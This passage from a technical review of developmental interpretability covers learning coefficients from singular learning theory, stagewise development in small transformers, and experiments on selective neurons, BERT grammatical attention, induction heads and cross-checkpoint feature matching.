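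Since $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, accuracy matters more as data accumulate. With few examples, a less accurate region $A$ with a low coefficient can hold most of the confidence. A more accurate region $B$ with a higher coefficient overtakes it when

$$n\,(L_A - L_B) = (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n + (c_B - c_A)$$

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out such a crossing for a network trained to reconstruct six numbers after compressing them into two dimensions. Only one number is nonzero at a time, and the network represents numbers as directions in the plane. In one solution, five directions form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth number. In another, all six form a hexagon.

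| Solution | Loss | $\lambda$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.62 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

The hexagon's coefficient is higher by 1.5 because it pins down three more parameters, the two coordinates of the sixth direction and a bias, and each adds ½. Its $c$ is higher because the prior favours small weights and the hexagon's are larger. The crossing is where

$$0.02055\,n = 1.5 \log n + 2.75$$

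which gives $n = 601$. At 500 examples the formula gives the pentagon about six times as much confidence as the hexagon, and at 700 it gives the hexagon about six times as much. By 1,000 examples the ratio is about 1,700 to 1. The change is rapid even though the data arrive steadily. When the researchers sampled weight settings from the Bayesian learner's distribution, the hexagon took over between 600 and 700 examples, as predicted. The agreement depends partly on $c$, which the theory doesn't determine well. Without it, the crossing would be at about 445.

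People often summarize the formula by saying that learning moves from simple solutions to complex ones, but "complex" here has an unusual meaning. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give the example of a model with one weight between 0 and 1,

$$f(x; w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$$

where $f_1$ returns its input and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. Near $w = 0$ the output differs from the lookup table's by a multiple of $w^8$, so the squared error grows as $w^{16}$ and the coefficient is $\tfrac{1}{16}$. Near $w = 1$ the error grows quadratically and the coefficient is ½. By this measure the lookup table is the simpler solution. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, because the weights of a real network are more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made algorithms. Still, it means that a rising coefficient doesn't by itself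 show that a network has learned a more sophisticated algorithm.

### Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

Mathematicians can calculate the coefficient exactly for only a few kinds of model. For other networks, Lau and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Start at the checkpoint's weights $w^*$ and take a random walk. Each step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on a small batch, pulls them back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise.
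2. Average the loss over the walk.
3. Subtract the loss at $w^*$.
4. Multiply the difference by $n\beta$, where $\beta = 1/\log n$.

With step size $\epsilon$ and a pull of strength $\gamma$, each step of the walk and the final estimate are

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L(w) + \gamma\,(w - w^*)\Big] + \text{noise of variance } \epsilon, \qquad \hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big[\overline{L} - L(w^*)\big]$$

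With a million examples, $n\beta$ is about 72,400. If the loss is 3.000 at the checkpoint and averages 3.002 over the walk, the estimate is about 145.

A single weight with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}kw^2$ shows why the scaling works. Without the pull, the walk settles into a spread of values whose average loss is $1/(2n\beta)$, whatever the steepness $k$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives ½, the correct value for a regular direction. The same calculation gives ¼ for a loss of $w^4$ and 0 for a weight that has no effect on the loss.

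The pull makes the estimate depend on steepness after all. The same weight then contributes

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{n\beta k}{n\beta k + \gamma}$$

If $n\beta = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 100$, a direction with $k = 10$ contributes 0.495 and one with $k = 0.01$ contributes 0.045. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that researchers have to choose how large a neighbourhood to explore. This choice affects which directions count.

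Lau and colleagues found step size to be the most important setting. If the step is too small, the walk may not settle and the estimate is too low, which also happens if the walk is stopped early. Too large a step makes the walk unstable and the estimate too high. If the pull toward the checkpoint is weak, the walk can reach weights with lower loss than the checkpoint's, which can make the estimate negative. If the pull is very strong, the loss has little effect on the walk.

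The estimates were accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true values are known. But *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that no theorem guarantees that the walk converges. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports that settings tuned for one small network did not transfer to another, where the estimate was 157 with an uncertainty of 57. No settings gave a valid estimate for a single neuron that had stopped mattering.

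Lau and colleagues therefore recommend comparing coefficient estimates from similar networks instead of relying on any one value. They trained image classifiers with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Most reached a training loss of almost zero, but those with lower coefficients did better on new images, a comparison that can be made with finished networks.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

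Vanessa Kosoy's complaint that the theory lacked a link between its ideal learner and gradient descent applies to the free energy formula. In the formula, jumps happen because the number of examples $n$ grows, but gradient descent may reuse the same 1,000 examples thousands of times without changing $n$. Researchers who work with the theory largely accept the point. Lau and colleagues write that the coefficient's role in determining which solutions a network tends to learn is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it extends to gradient descent. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) calls Bayesian learning the best-understood method for such models.

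Chen, Lau and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning in their toy model. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting near a solution in which four directions form a square. The loss stayed level while the weights were near one polygon and dropped as they moved to another. The estimated coefficient rose with each drop, as the formula would suggest. However, they never saw gradient descent go from the pentagon to the hexagon, the transition for which they had the best Bayesian prediction. That transition may be too improbable at each step, or a region of high loss may lie between the two polygons.

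They respond to this mismatch with a weaker claim, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every transition in training should correspond to a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions, but some Bayesian transitions may never happen in training. Their calculations supported this for most of the transitions they saw. Two were inconclusive because the Bayesian crossing would occur with so few examples that small errors in the constants matter.

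Even if the hypothesis is true, we can't use the formula to predict which transitions a given run will make, or at which step. The coefficient itself doesn't have this problem, since it describes the shape of the loss and not how the weights got there. Researchers can use it as a measurement without the Bayesian theory, but then they need other evidence of what a change in it means. They already had that evidence for the toy model. Elhage and colleagues had described the polygons, and Chen, Lau and colleagues found further variants, including some with outputs that never activate, by analysing a formula for the loss. The jumps in the coefficient did not lead them to an unknown structure.

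### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the estimator to checkpoints of two transformers, one of them a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the curve of estimated coefficients and treated the places where it levelled off as boundaries between stages. Then they looked for changes in the model that matched these stages.

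| Training steps | Main change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learns to predict the next token from the current one alone. |
| 900–6,500 | It starts to use position and learns common sequences of three or four tokens. |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token form. |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form. |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change. |

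The other transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned a form of regression. It was given pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, and had to predict the output for a new input. It first learned to make the best guess possible without using the examples, and between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use them. Over the next two stages, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones. There was again no significant change in the final stage.

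The boundaries are fairly robust. Five language models with different random seeds all went through the first four stages, although three of them had extra boundaries late in training. In the regression model, standard measures of curvature missed three of the four boundaries. But the result depends on how much the researchers smooth the curve and how flat they require it to be. The theory also defines the coefficient only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates by using a strong pull, but they consider it an open question why this works.

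*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, says the coefficient jumps when a new piece of internal structure forms. These transformers fit that description only loosely, since the language model's coefficient fell while the previous-token heads were forming. In the formula's standard account, the coefficient rises as the loss falls. A simplification that lowered the coefficient at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a full theory of such simplifications. They also expect changes in larger models to be more gradual.

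The stages mostly showed when known structures formed. Earlier work had described the induction circuit and supplied the tests for it. One of these tests showed that the attention heads that later formed the circuit began to read each other's output in the second stage, before any measurable change in attention patterns or predictions. When the circuit appears to start forming therefore depends on which sign a researcher looks for, which makes it harder to draw conclusions from two changes happening at the same time.

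While the regression model's coefficient fell sharply, many weights in its last normalization layer went to zero, so its answer depended on only a few dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this collapse explains part of the fall. The falling coefficient is a good reason to look for such a collapse, but the zeros are also visible in the final weights.

Barez and colleagues caution that the evidence for the coefficient is largely retrospective. Researchers had matched transitions to known events only after training, and no one had yet used the coefficient to predict a transition. In the transformers, too, researchers matched changes in behaviour to the stages after setting the boundaries, and with enough measures of a model's behaviour, some will change in any given stage.

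### Coefficients for single attention heads

A single number for a whole network can't show which part changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied the same kind of language model but varied the weights of only one attention head at a time. This gave a curve of the coefficient for each head across training.

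The curves started similar and then diverged. The researchers had separately sorted the heads into those that attend to the previous token, those that attend to the current one, induction heads, and "multigram" heads, which help predict memorized sequences whose tokens need not be adjacent. An automatic clustering of the curves produced the same groups. In the second layer, induction heads and bracket-matching heads had low coefficients, and heads that had memorized more sequences had higher coefficients.

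Each of these estimates uses only one checkpoint and some data, so anyone with the finished network can calculate the last point on every curve. That point separates many of the heads. It could also help to choose between accounts of a head, since a low coefficient would count against the claim that the head stores thousands of memorized sequences. Wang and colleagues also distinguished two induction heads with nearly identical final coefficients without using an earlier checkpoint. They measured the coefficients again on computer code, and one head's was clearly higher. Ablations confirmed that this head was more involved in predicting repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

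The earlier points on the curves show when changes happened during training. For example, the two induction heads contributed to in-context learning (getting better at predicting a text by using its earlier parts) at different times. Comparing checkpoints can also make a value easier to interpret than it would be alone. Wang and colleagues don't trust the absolute values of their estimates, but they are more confident in the order of two heads.

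The sequence of stages was most useful in finding a new circuit, in which heads in different layers work together to predict complicated multigrams. The two-layer model at first behaved like a one-layer model, then began to differ around the third stage. Wang and colleagues reasoned that any cooperation between layers would probably start then, and might displace what the heads had learned about simpler sequences. They tested this by measuring the coefficients on text generated by a one-layer model, and supported the result with other methods. Among these studies, this is the clearest case of stages leading researchers to a structure they didn't already know. The researchers knew from the checkpoints when to look, though they might also have found the circuit in the finished model by other methods.

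Wang and colleagues make a more general argument for studying development. Just as an animal's anatomy must be able to grow from an embryo, a network's structure must be one that training can reach by lowering the loss at each stage. This is close to the principle that premise 5 lacks. But to use it against a particular decomposition, researchers would have to show that training could not have built the network that way. The coefficients don't show this, because a head has the same curve however we divide it into parts.

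### Maps of how a model predicts tokens

Susceptibilities give more detail than coefficients. Researchers again sample weights near a checkpoint and measure, roughly, how the loss on one token in its context varies with the effect of changing one component. Repeating this for every component gives each token a list of numbers that reflects how the model predicts it.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) turns these lists into a two-dimensional map at successive checkpoints, with a technique biologists use to follow gene activity in embryos. Tokens that follow the same kind of pattern appear in the same part of the map. The paper presents the maps mainly as a new view of a development that researchers already understood well, but it also identifies a less familiar group of tokens related to counting spaces, which it calls the "spacing fin".

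Mapping the last checkpoint doesn't require the earlier checkpoints, which show when the groups separated. The maps also developed in similar ways in four runs with different seeds, so the record of any one run adds little to what the other three would show. The measurements also take a lot of computation. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used 16 to 40 GPUs at once to compute susceptibilities for each of five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters.

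### Comparing the geometry with a known circuit

A better test of these methods would compare them with a mechanism identified by other means in a larger model. In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun did this in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, using all 154 public checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The task was to close nested brackets of several types correctly.

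They first used interventions to find a circuit of 26 components in the finished model. The circuit encodes each bracket, tracks which ones are still open, finds the type that must close next and produces the answer. Removing the directions that represent the open brackets lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions left it at about 60%.

They then found that the usual estimator, under standard settings, did not measure the loss near the checkpoint, because its random walk moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this determined almost all of the estimate. Ji and colleagues instead moved the weights of one component at a time by small random amounts that preserved the predictions, and measured how steeply the loss rose on average, a quantity called the Fisher trace.

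For each of the model's 144 components, they compared changes in this steepness between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the effect of ablating the component. After they allowed for the model's overall progress, the median correlation was 0.51. It was still 0.50 when they replaced the component's own ablation effects with the median for the whole model. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend all the components shared, and a rise in steepness is weak evidence of which component is becoming important.

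A second measure, closer to the learning coefficient, was the number of directions in a component's weights that the data constrained. It was more specific to each component, and changes in it had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in the component's own ablation effects. But for the 26 components of the circuit, the correlation was 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, so the count barely changed. A method that looks for stages in this count could therefore miss a mechanism that is becoming more important.

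The study's most relevant result for developmental inference came from ablating attention heads at different checkpoints. It did not use the geometry to discover the circuit. In a test with two types of bracket, three heads in the same layer supported the behaviour at different points in training. The table shows how much removing each head reduced the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one, so a negative number means that removing the head increased this preference.

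| Training step | Head 4 | Head 5 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.28 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 3,000 | −0.14 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 32,000 | −0.24 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| 143,000 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.22 |

A researcher looking for the first head that helped would have picked head 4, which slightly lowers the finished model's score on this test. Ji and colleagues still include all three heads in their circuit, among the heads that read the required bracket type. A head can still carry relevant information after its output stops helping.

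The eight heads in the first layer became less redundant between step 32,000 and the end of training. At step 32,000, removing all eight reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08, so the heads could largely compensate for one another. At the end of training, removing all eight reduced the preference by 1.56, and the individual effects added up to 1.33. The intact model's preference was about 3.5 at both steps, so its performance didn't reveal the change. Someone who had worked out the heads' roles at step 32,000 would have had to repeat the ablations on the finished model to find that those roles had changed.

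## Findings from training that changed the explanation of a finished network

The best evidence that training history is worth studying comes from cases where it changed how researchers explained networks they had already examined. The few well-documented cases concern neurons that respond to one class of image, attention heads that follow grammar, induction heads, and text classifiers that generalize in different ways. The order of events during training was rarely enough on its own to change the explanation.

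### Neurons that respond to one class

In a network that sorts images into classes, many neurons respond much more strongly to one class than to the others, even in layers far from the output. They looked like natural units of explanation, because a researcher could label each neuron with its favourite class. The usual measure is the class selectivity index. If $\mu_{\max}$ is a neuron's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others, the index is

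$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A neuron that averages 3 on the class it responds to most strongly and 1 on the rest has an index of 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

Several studies removed single selective neurons from finished networks and found little effect on overall accuracy, while one that removed many together found that selectivity helped. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that such ablations can't show whether a network needs selectivity. If several neurons carry the same information, removing one does little harm even when the information is essential. And removing a selective neuron after training doesn't show whether the network needed to learn that selectivity.

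They changed the training loss instead, adding a term for the average selectivity $\overline{SI}$ of the network's neurons:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, penalizing selectivity (negative $\alpha$) enough to lower its average from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy fell below its original level only when selectivity dropped to about 0.10 or less. Rewarding selectivity (positive $\alpha$) lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and a strong reward lowered it to about 25%. In another network, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about two points.

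Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalized networks had moved their selectivity from single neurons into mixtures of neurons. They searched for the most selective mixtures and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity there too. Their results show that training can reach equally good or better solutions with less selectivity, but not that selective neurons harm an ordinary network, because a penalized network has different weights.

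To find out why networks learn selective neurons if they don't need them, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied the training of ResNet-50, a larger classifier, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. In its early and intermediate layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and fell over the next few. It stayed high in the last group of layers, which have to separate the classes. Ablating selective neurons in the early and intermediate layers generally did more damage in the first epochs than later, but ablating random neurons did even more damage at every stage.

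The researchers then applied a strong penalty, with $\alpha = -20$, to the early and intermediate layers. Networks penalized from the start of training did much worse than unpenalized ones, but networks penalized from the end of the first epoch or later did almost as well. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in these layers are left over from a period when the network needed them. They suggest that a network is nearly linear at first, so its later layers can make crude decisions using class information from earlier ones.

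The evidence that the network needs these neurons early in training is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A network penalized for only the first four epochs had caught up by epoch 20. A mild penalty of $\alpha = -1$ from the start made little difference, and in ResNet18 a penalty of that strength gave the best accuracy. The strong penalty might also disrupt early learning for reasons mostly unrelated to selectivity. At an average selectivity of 0.3, it adds 6 to the loss, while a network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of only about 6.9. Applying a penalty of similar size to an unrelated property would help distinguish these explanations.

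Studying training provided a plausible reason why the selective neurons exist, but an experiment on the finished network was enough to show that they were poor units of explanation. When Ranadive and colleagues ablated neurons in the fully trained ResNet-50, removing the most selective ones from the early and intermediate layers did less damage than removing random ones. In the last group of layers, removing the most selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones.

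### Attention to grammar in BERT

Ablations of finished BERT models suggest that the models use their grammatical attention heads to process grammar, but Chen and colleagues doubted that this evidence was enough. The order in which grammatical attention and grammatical ability appeared during training isn't enough either, because an earlier change might have produced both.

Suppressing the attention during training tests this possibility. Chen and colleagues trained BERT with the loss

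$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

where $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss for filling in hidden words. The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and $\gamma$ measures the strongest attention that any head gives from one word of the pair to the other, added over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes this attention and a negative one rewards it.

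When the researchers suppressed the attention, the sudden rise in grammar scores disappeared. The ability should have stayed intact if it and the attention were separate effects of an earlier change. The ability also still followed the attention when the researchers changed the timing. The causal claim rests on these two results, because the order in which the attention and the ability originally appeared fits either explanation.

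In the grammar test, the network must pick the acceptable sentence from two nearly identical ones, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Grammatical attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar score | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
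| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Penalized for first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Chen and colleagues overstate their case when they call grammatical attention necessary for grammatical ability. At 100,000 steps, models penalized for this attention still scored 17 points above chance on grammar, compared with 24 for ordinary models. Rewarding the attention made the overall loss much worse and had no clear effect on the grammar scores, so more of it isn't generally better.

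The effect of a temporary penalty depended on the penalty's length. After 3,000 steps of suppression, grammatical attention formed sooner than usual and rose more sharply. These models had a slightly lower loss than ordinary ones at 100,000 steps, but the advantage was gone by 300,000. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the rise in grammatical attention, and when suppression lasted long enough, there was no clear rise.

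Models did worst when the researchers lifted the penalty at around step 6,000. At that point, models under the penalty were starting to learn an alternative strategy, which seems to make more use of distant words. Chen and colleagues infer that this strategy competes with grammatical attention. The brief penalty had no lasting effect on the loss, but it may have had one on behaviour. Predictions differed more between briefly penalized and ordinary models than between two ordinary runs. Researchers can detect that difference by comparing the finished models' outputs, but the comparison doesn't explain it.

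No experiment on a finished BERT could show what it would have learned without grammatical attention. But a more specific intervention might show whether it now uses particular heads to judge grammar. In "The patients that the doctor saw respect themselves", a researcher could redirect a head's attention from "patients" to "doctor" and see whether the model starts to prefer a singular pronoun. Studying BERT's training gave researchers more reason to accept the original interpretation and showed that grammatical attention has drawbacks as well as benefits.

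### Induction heads and in-context learning

Later experiments greatly narrowed a conclusion about induction heads that researchers had drawn partly from training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 just as induction heads formed, then stayed level. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed little in-context learning.

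They didn't rely on timing alone. In one experiment, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of an induction circuit. The researchers let each head mix a position's key, which the head uses to score that position, with the key from the position before:

$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1 - s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $s$ to a value between 0 and 1 for each head. With this change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The researchers also ablated heads in small finished models. In the attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

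Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models. They suggested that the jump might mark the point at which a model learns to combine its layers, which could make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. They also noted that the mechanism behind in-context learning could change later while the measure stayed level. Their evidence that induction heads explained in-context learning was therefore stronger for when it appeared than for the end of training.

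In-context learning more commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, also known as few-shot learning. For instance, a model should answer "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs together encode the task. To find function vector heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.

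Ablating only one kind of head was difficult because heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top 2% of function vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they ablated function vector heads. They used 12 finished models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In those with more than a billion, ablating induction heads affected few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function vector heads reduced it much more. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

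Induction heads did have the larger effect on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, at least in models with more than 345 million parameters. Their conclusion may therefore hold for that measure, but it doesn't extend to few-shot learning in larger models. Researchers needed only finished models to find this out.

Ablation shows that the larger finished models depend mainly on function vector heads for few-shot accuracy, but the timing of the checkpoints alone would have suggested induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, around when few-shot accuracy began to rise, and function vector heads appeared at about step 16,000.

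Both results could be right if induction heads first enable few-shot learning and function vector heads take over later. Biderman and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt's study as showing that models rely less on induction heads as they memorize tasks in their weights. But Yin and Steinhardt didn't measure a change in reliance, because they scored heads at eight checkpoints and ablated them only in finished models.

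Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, while no function vector head later became an induction head. They lean towards thinking that induction heads are a stepping stone to function vector heads. Alternatively, some heads might perform both functions, and their induction scores might fall as they take on other functions. They suggested removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

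Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, carried out a similar experiment. They trained language models with a billion parameters on a loss that ignored every token an induction head could predict:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $U$ contains the positions where the current token and the one before it have not already occurred together in the text. This excluded the 31.7% of training tokens that could be copied from earlier text. The resulting models developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and their accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. The number of excluded tokens doesn't explain the drop, because a model trained without an equal number of randomly chosen tokens repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy at step 5,000, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. The model trained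 without the copyable tokens reached 13.3%.

If few-shot learning depended on the sudden formation of induction heads, suppressing copying should have delayed or prevented it. Şahin and colleagues tested this on 34 tasks that require more than copying from the prompt. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the model with suppressed copying 19.5%. In some tasks, one of the examples happens to have the right answer, so copying can still help. When the researchers removed such examples, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the model with suppressed copying 22.1%. Both models began to learn the tasks at about the same time. Function vector heads also developed in both, which is evidence against the idea that they need strong induction heads as a precursor.

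The researchers also compared the losses on the 50th and 500th tokens using only tokens that copying couldn't predict. The sudden jump then disappeared from the ordinary model, so it had mostly reflected the ability to copy, which is what induction heads do by definition.

This is the clearest case in which training history misled researchers. Induction heads and in-context learning had appeared together in models of many sizes, but few-shot learning didn't need the sudden change that produced most of the induction heads. The suppressed models still had some induction heads, and perhaps a few weak ones are enough for few-shot learning. A stricter version of the experiment also ignored near-copies, such as the same word with and without a space before it, and reduced random repetition by 89%. With the helpful examples removed, the model from this version still beat the ordinary one on 16 of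 the 26 tasks where they differed significantly. However, the main results come from a single random seed, and accuracy was low in all the models.

Encouraging induction heads doesn't reliably improve few-shot learning either. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short repeated sequences of random tokens into the training text of models with 130 million to a billion parameters. In the two smaller sizes, this produced strong induction scores in earlier layers and in slightly more heads. Few-shot performance didn't consistently improve, and at a billion parameters the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple few-shot tasks. The repeated sequences replaced some natural text, which may explain part of the difference.

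Sabry and Belz then ablated the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores in each layer of the finished models. The table shows the change in accuracy on the simple few-shot tasks, relative to the intact model.

| Parameters | Natural text only | With repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6% | −4.9% |
| 500 million | −14.6% | −10.3% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −14.5% |

The models trained on natural text depended more on these heads, even at the smaller sizes where the added sequences had spread induction across more heads. The figures are noisy, since ablating random heads raised the accuracy of the smallest natural-text model by 17%. Sabry and Belz selected heads by induction score alone, so some of the damage may come from ablating heads that also carry function vectors. Still, a high induction score doesn't show how much a model relies on a head.

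Even a correct account of how an ability first arose may not apply to the finished network. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singh and colleagues in which in-context learning appeared only early in training. If an ability can disappear, studying the structures present when it began may reveal little about what the final weights do.

### Text classifiers that generalize differently

The clusters of text classifiers that Saphra and her coauthors found raise a question about a whole set of networks. Juneja and colleagues, including Saphra, reported the study in 2023. To see how two finished models with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ are related, researchers can move in a straight line from one to the other and compute the loss along the way:

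$$L\big((1-t)\,w_A + t\,w_B\big), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Two models are connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights, and separated if it rises to a barrier. In the network $abx$, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-2)^2$, the weights $(a, b) = (1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$ both give a loss of 0, and halfway between them the loss is only 0.03. The weights $(-1, -2)$ also give a loss of 0, but the line from $(1, 2)$ to $(-1, -2)$ passes through $(0, 0)$, where the loss is 2.

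All three settings compute the same function, so a barrier between two networks doesn't by itself show that they behave differently. For the text classifiers, though, Saphra reports in The Gradient that she and her coauthors could use a model's connections to other models to predict how it would generalize.

The finished models alone couldn't show whether models in the worse cluster were stuck there or would have left it with more training. Even if every run would eventually reach the better cluster, stopping them all at the same step could leave some in the worse one. Judging by the checkpoints, models near the centre of the worse cluster were stuck, but at least some of the others were not.

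Observing training changed the explanation most in this case. It helped because the question was about training itself. A researcher who wants to know how one particular classifier generalizes can test it on unfamiliar inputs, and the result doesn't depend on how the classifier reached its final weights.

In the study that Biderman and colleagues describe, Li and colleagues (2025) linked differences in generalization across hundreds of small models to differences in attention patterns. Having hundreds of models gives a researcher a better chance of finding such a link than having only the 25 BERT models whose grammatical attention didn't predict their scores. But a correlation across models may have a common cause, so showing that one model's behaviour depends on its attention pattern still requires intervening on that model. Researchers can do both the comparison and the intervention without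 checkpoints from training.

### What observation, intervention and comparison contributed

These studies drew on three kinds of evidence, and the table shows what each contributed.

| Case | Observing training | Changing training | Comparing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-selective neurons | Suggested that they were left over from early training | Showed that networks can do well with less selectivity | Not the main evidence |
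| Grammatical attention | Suggested that grammatical ability depended on it | Provided the causal evidence | Found no correlation |
| Induction heads | Suggested too broad a role in in-context learning | Showed that few-shot learning can develop with much less copying | Not the main evidence |
| Text classifiers | Showed that slow training didn't explain the clusters fully | Not used | Found the clusters |
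| Small models with different attention patterns | Not the main evidence | Not used | Linked attention to generalization |

Changing training produced the strongest evidence about how networks learn, but the best evidence about what a particular finished network uses usually came from ablating that network. In the 2026 bracket-matching study, for example, ablating the finished model showed that the first attention head to help during training no longer helped.

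Observing training gave researchers hypotheses to test, a contribution that these comparisons of evidence can understate. Chen and colleagues suppressed grammatical attention after seeing it appear just before grammatical ability, and Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying because induction heads and in-context learning had appeared together. One hypothesis largely held up and the other did not, although the timing had looked equally suggestive in both cases.

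## Following features and circuits between checkpoints

To tell when part of a network formed or whether its function later changed, researchers have to identify the same part at different checkpoints. This is fairly easy for attention heads, because training changes a head's weights but not its place in the architecture. Researchers only have to determine what the head does at each checkpoint. Features are harder to follow because they have no fixed place. Researchers have to find a feature again at every checkpoint, when its direction, the inputs that activate it and its effect on later layers may all have changed.

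### Three ways to match features

Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents whether a word is a number or a colour, and the two directions swap during training.

| Words | Activation at the early checkpoint | Activation at the late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| seven, forty | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| red, blue | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

An autoencoder at each checkpoint would find one feature for numbers and one for colours. If we match features by direction, the early number feature pairs with the late colour feature, because both have the direction (1, 0). We would conclude that a number feature had turned into a colour feature. If we match features by how strongly they fire on the same inputs, the early number feature pairs with the late number feature, and we would conclude that it had rotated by 90 degrees. Matching by firing seems better if later layers changed in step with the rotation, since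 the feature still does the same job. But if a later layer still responds to (1, 0) in the same way, it now processes colours the way it used to process numbers, and matching by direction describes that change better.

Another option is a crosscoder, which fits a single dictionary to several checkpoints at once. For each input, it combines the activations $x_c$ from every checkpoint $c$ into one list of strengths $f$, and then reconstructs each checkpoint's activation with that checkpoint's own directions $d_i^c$:

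$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^c\, x_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^c + b_c$$

Training minimizes

$$\sum_c \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i^c \rVert$$

The length of $d_i^c$ shows how strongly entry $i$ is present at checkpoint $c$. In the example, a crosscoder can use one entry for numbers, with the direction (1, 0) early in training and (0, 1) late. This agrees with matching features by when they fire, because a crosscoder gives each entry the same activation strength on a given input at every checkpoint.

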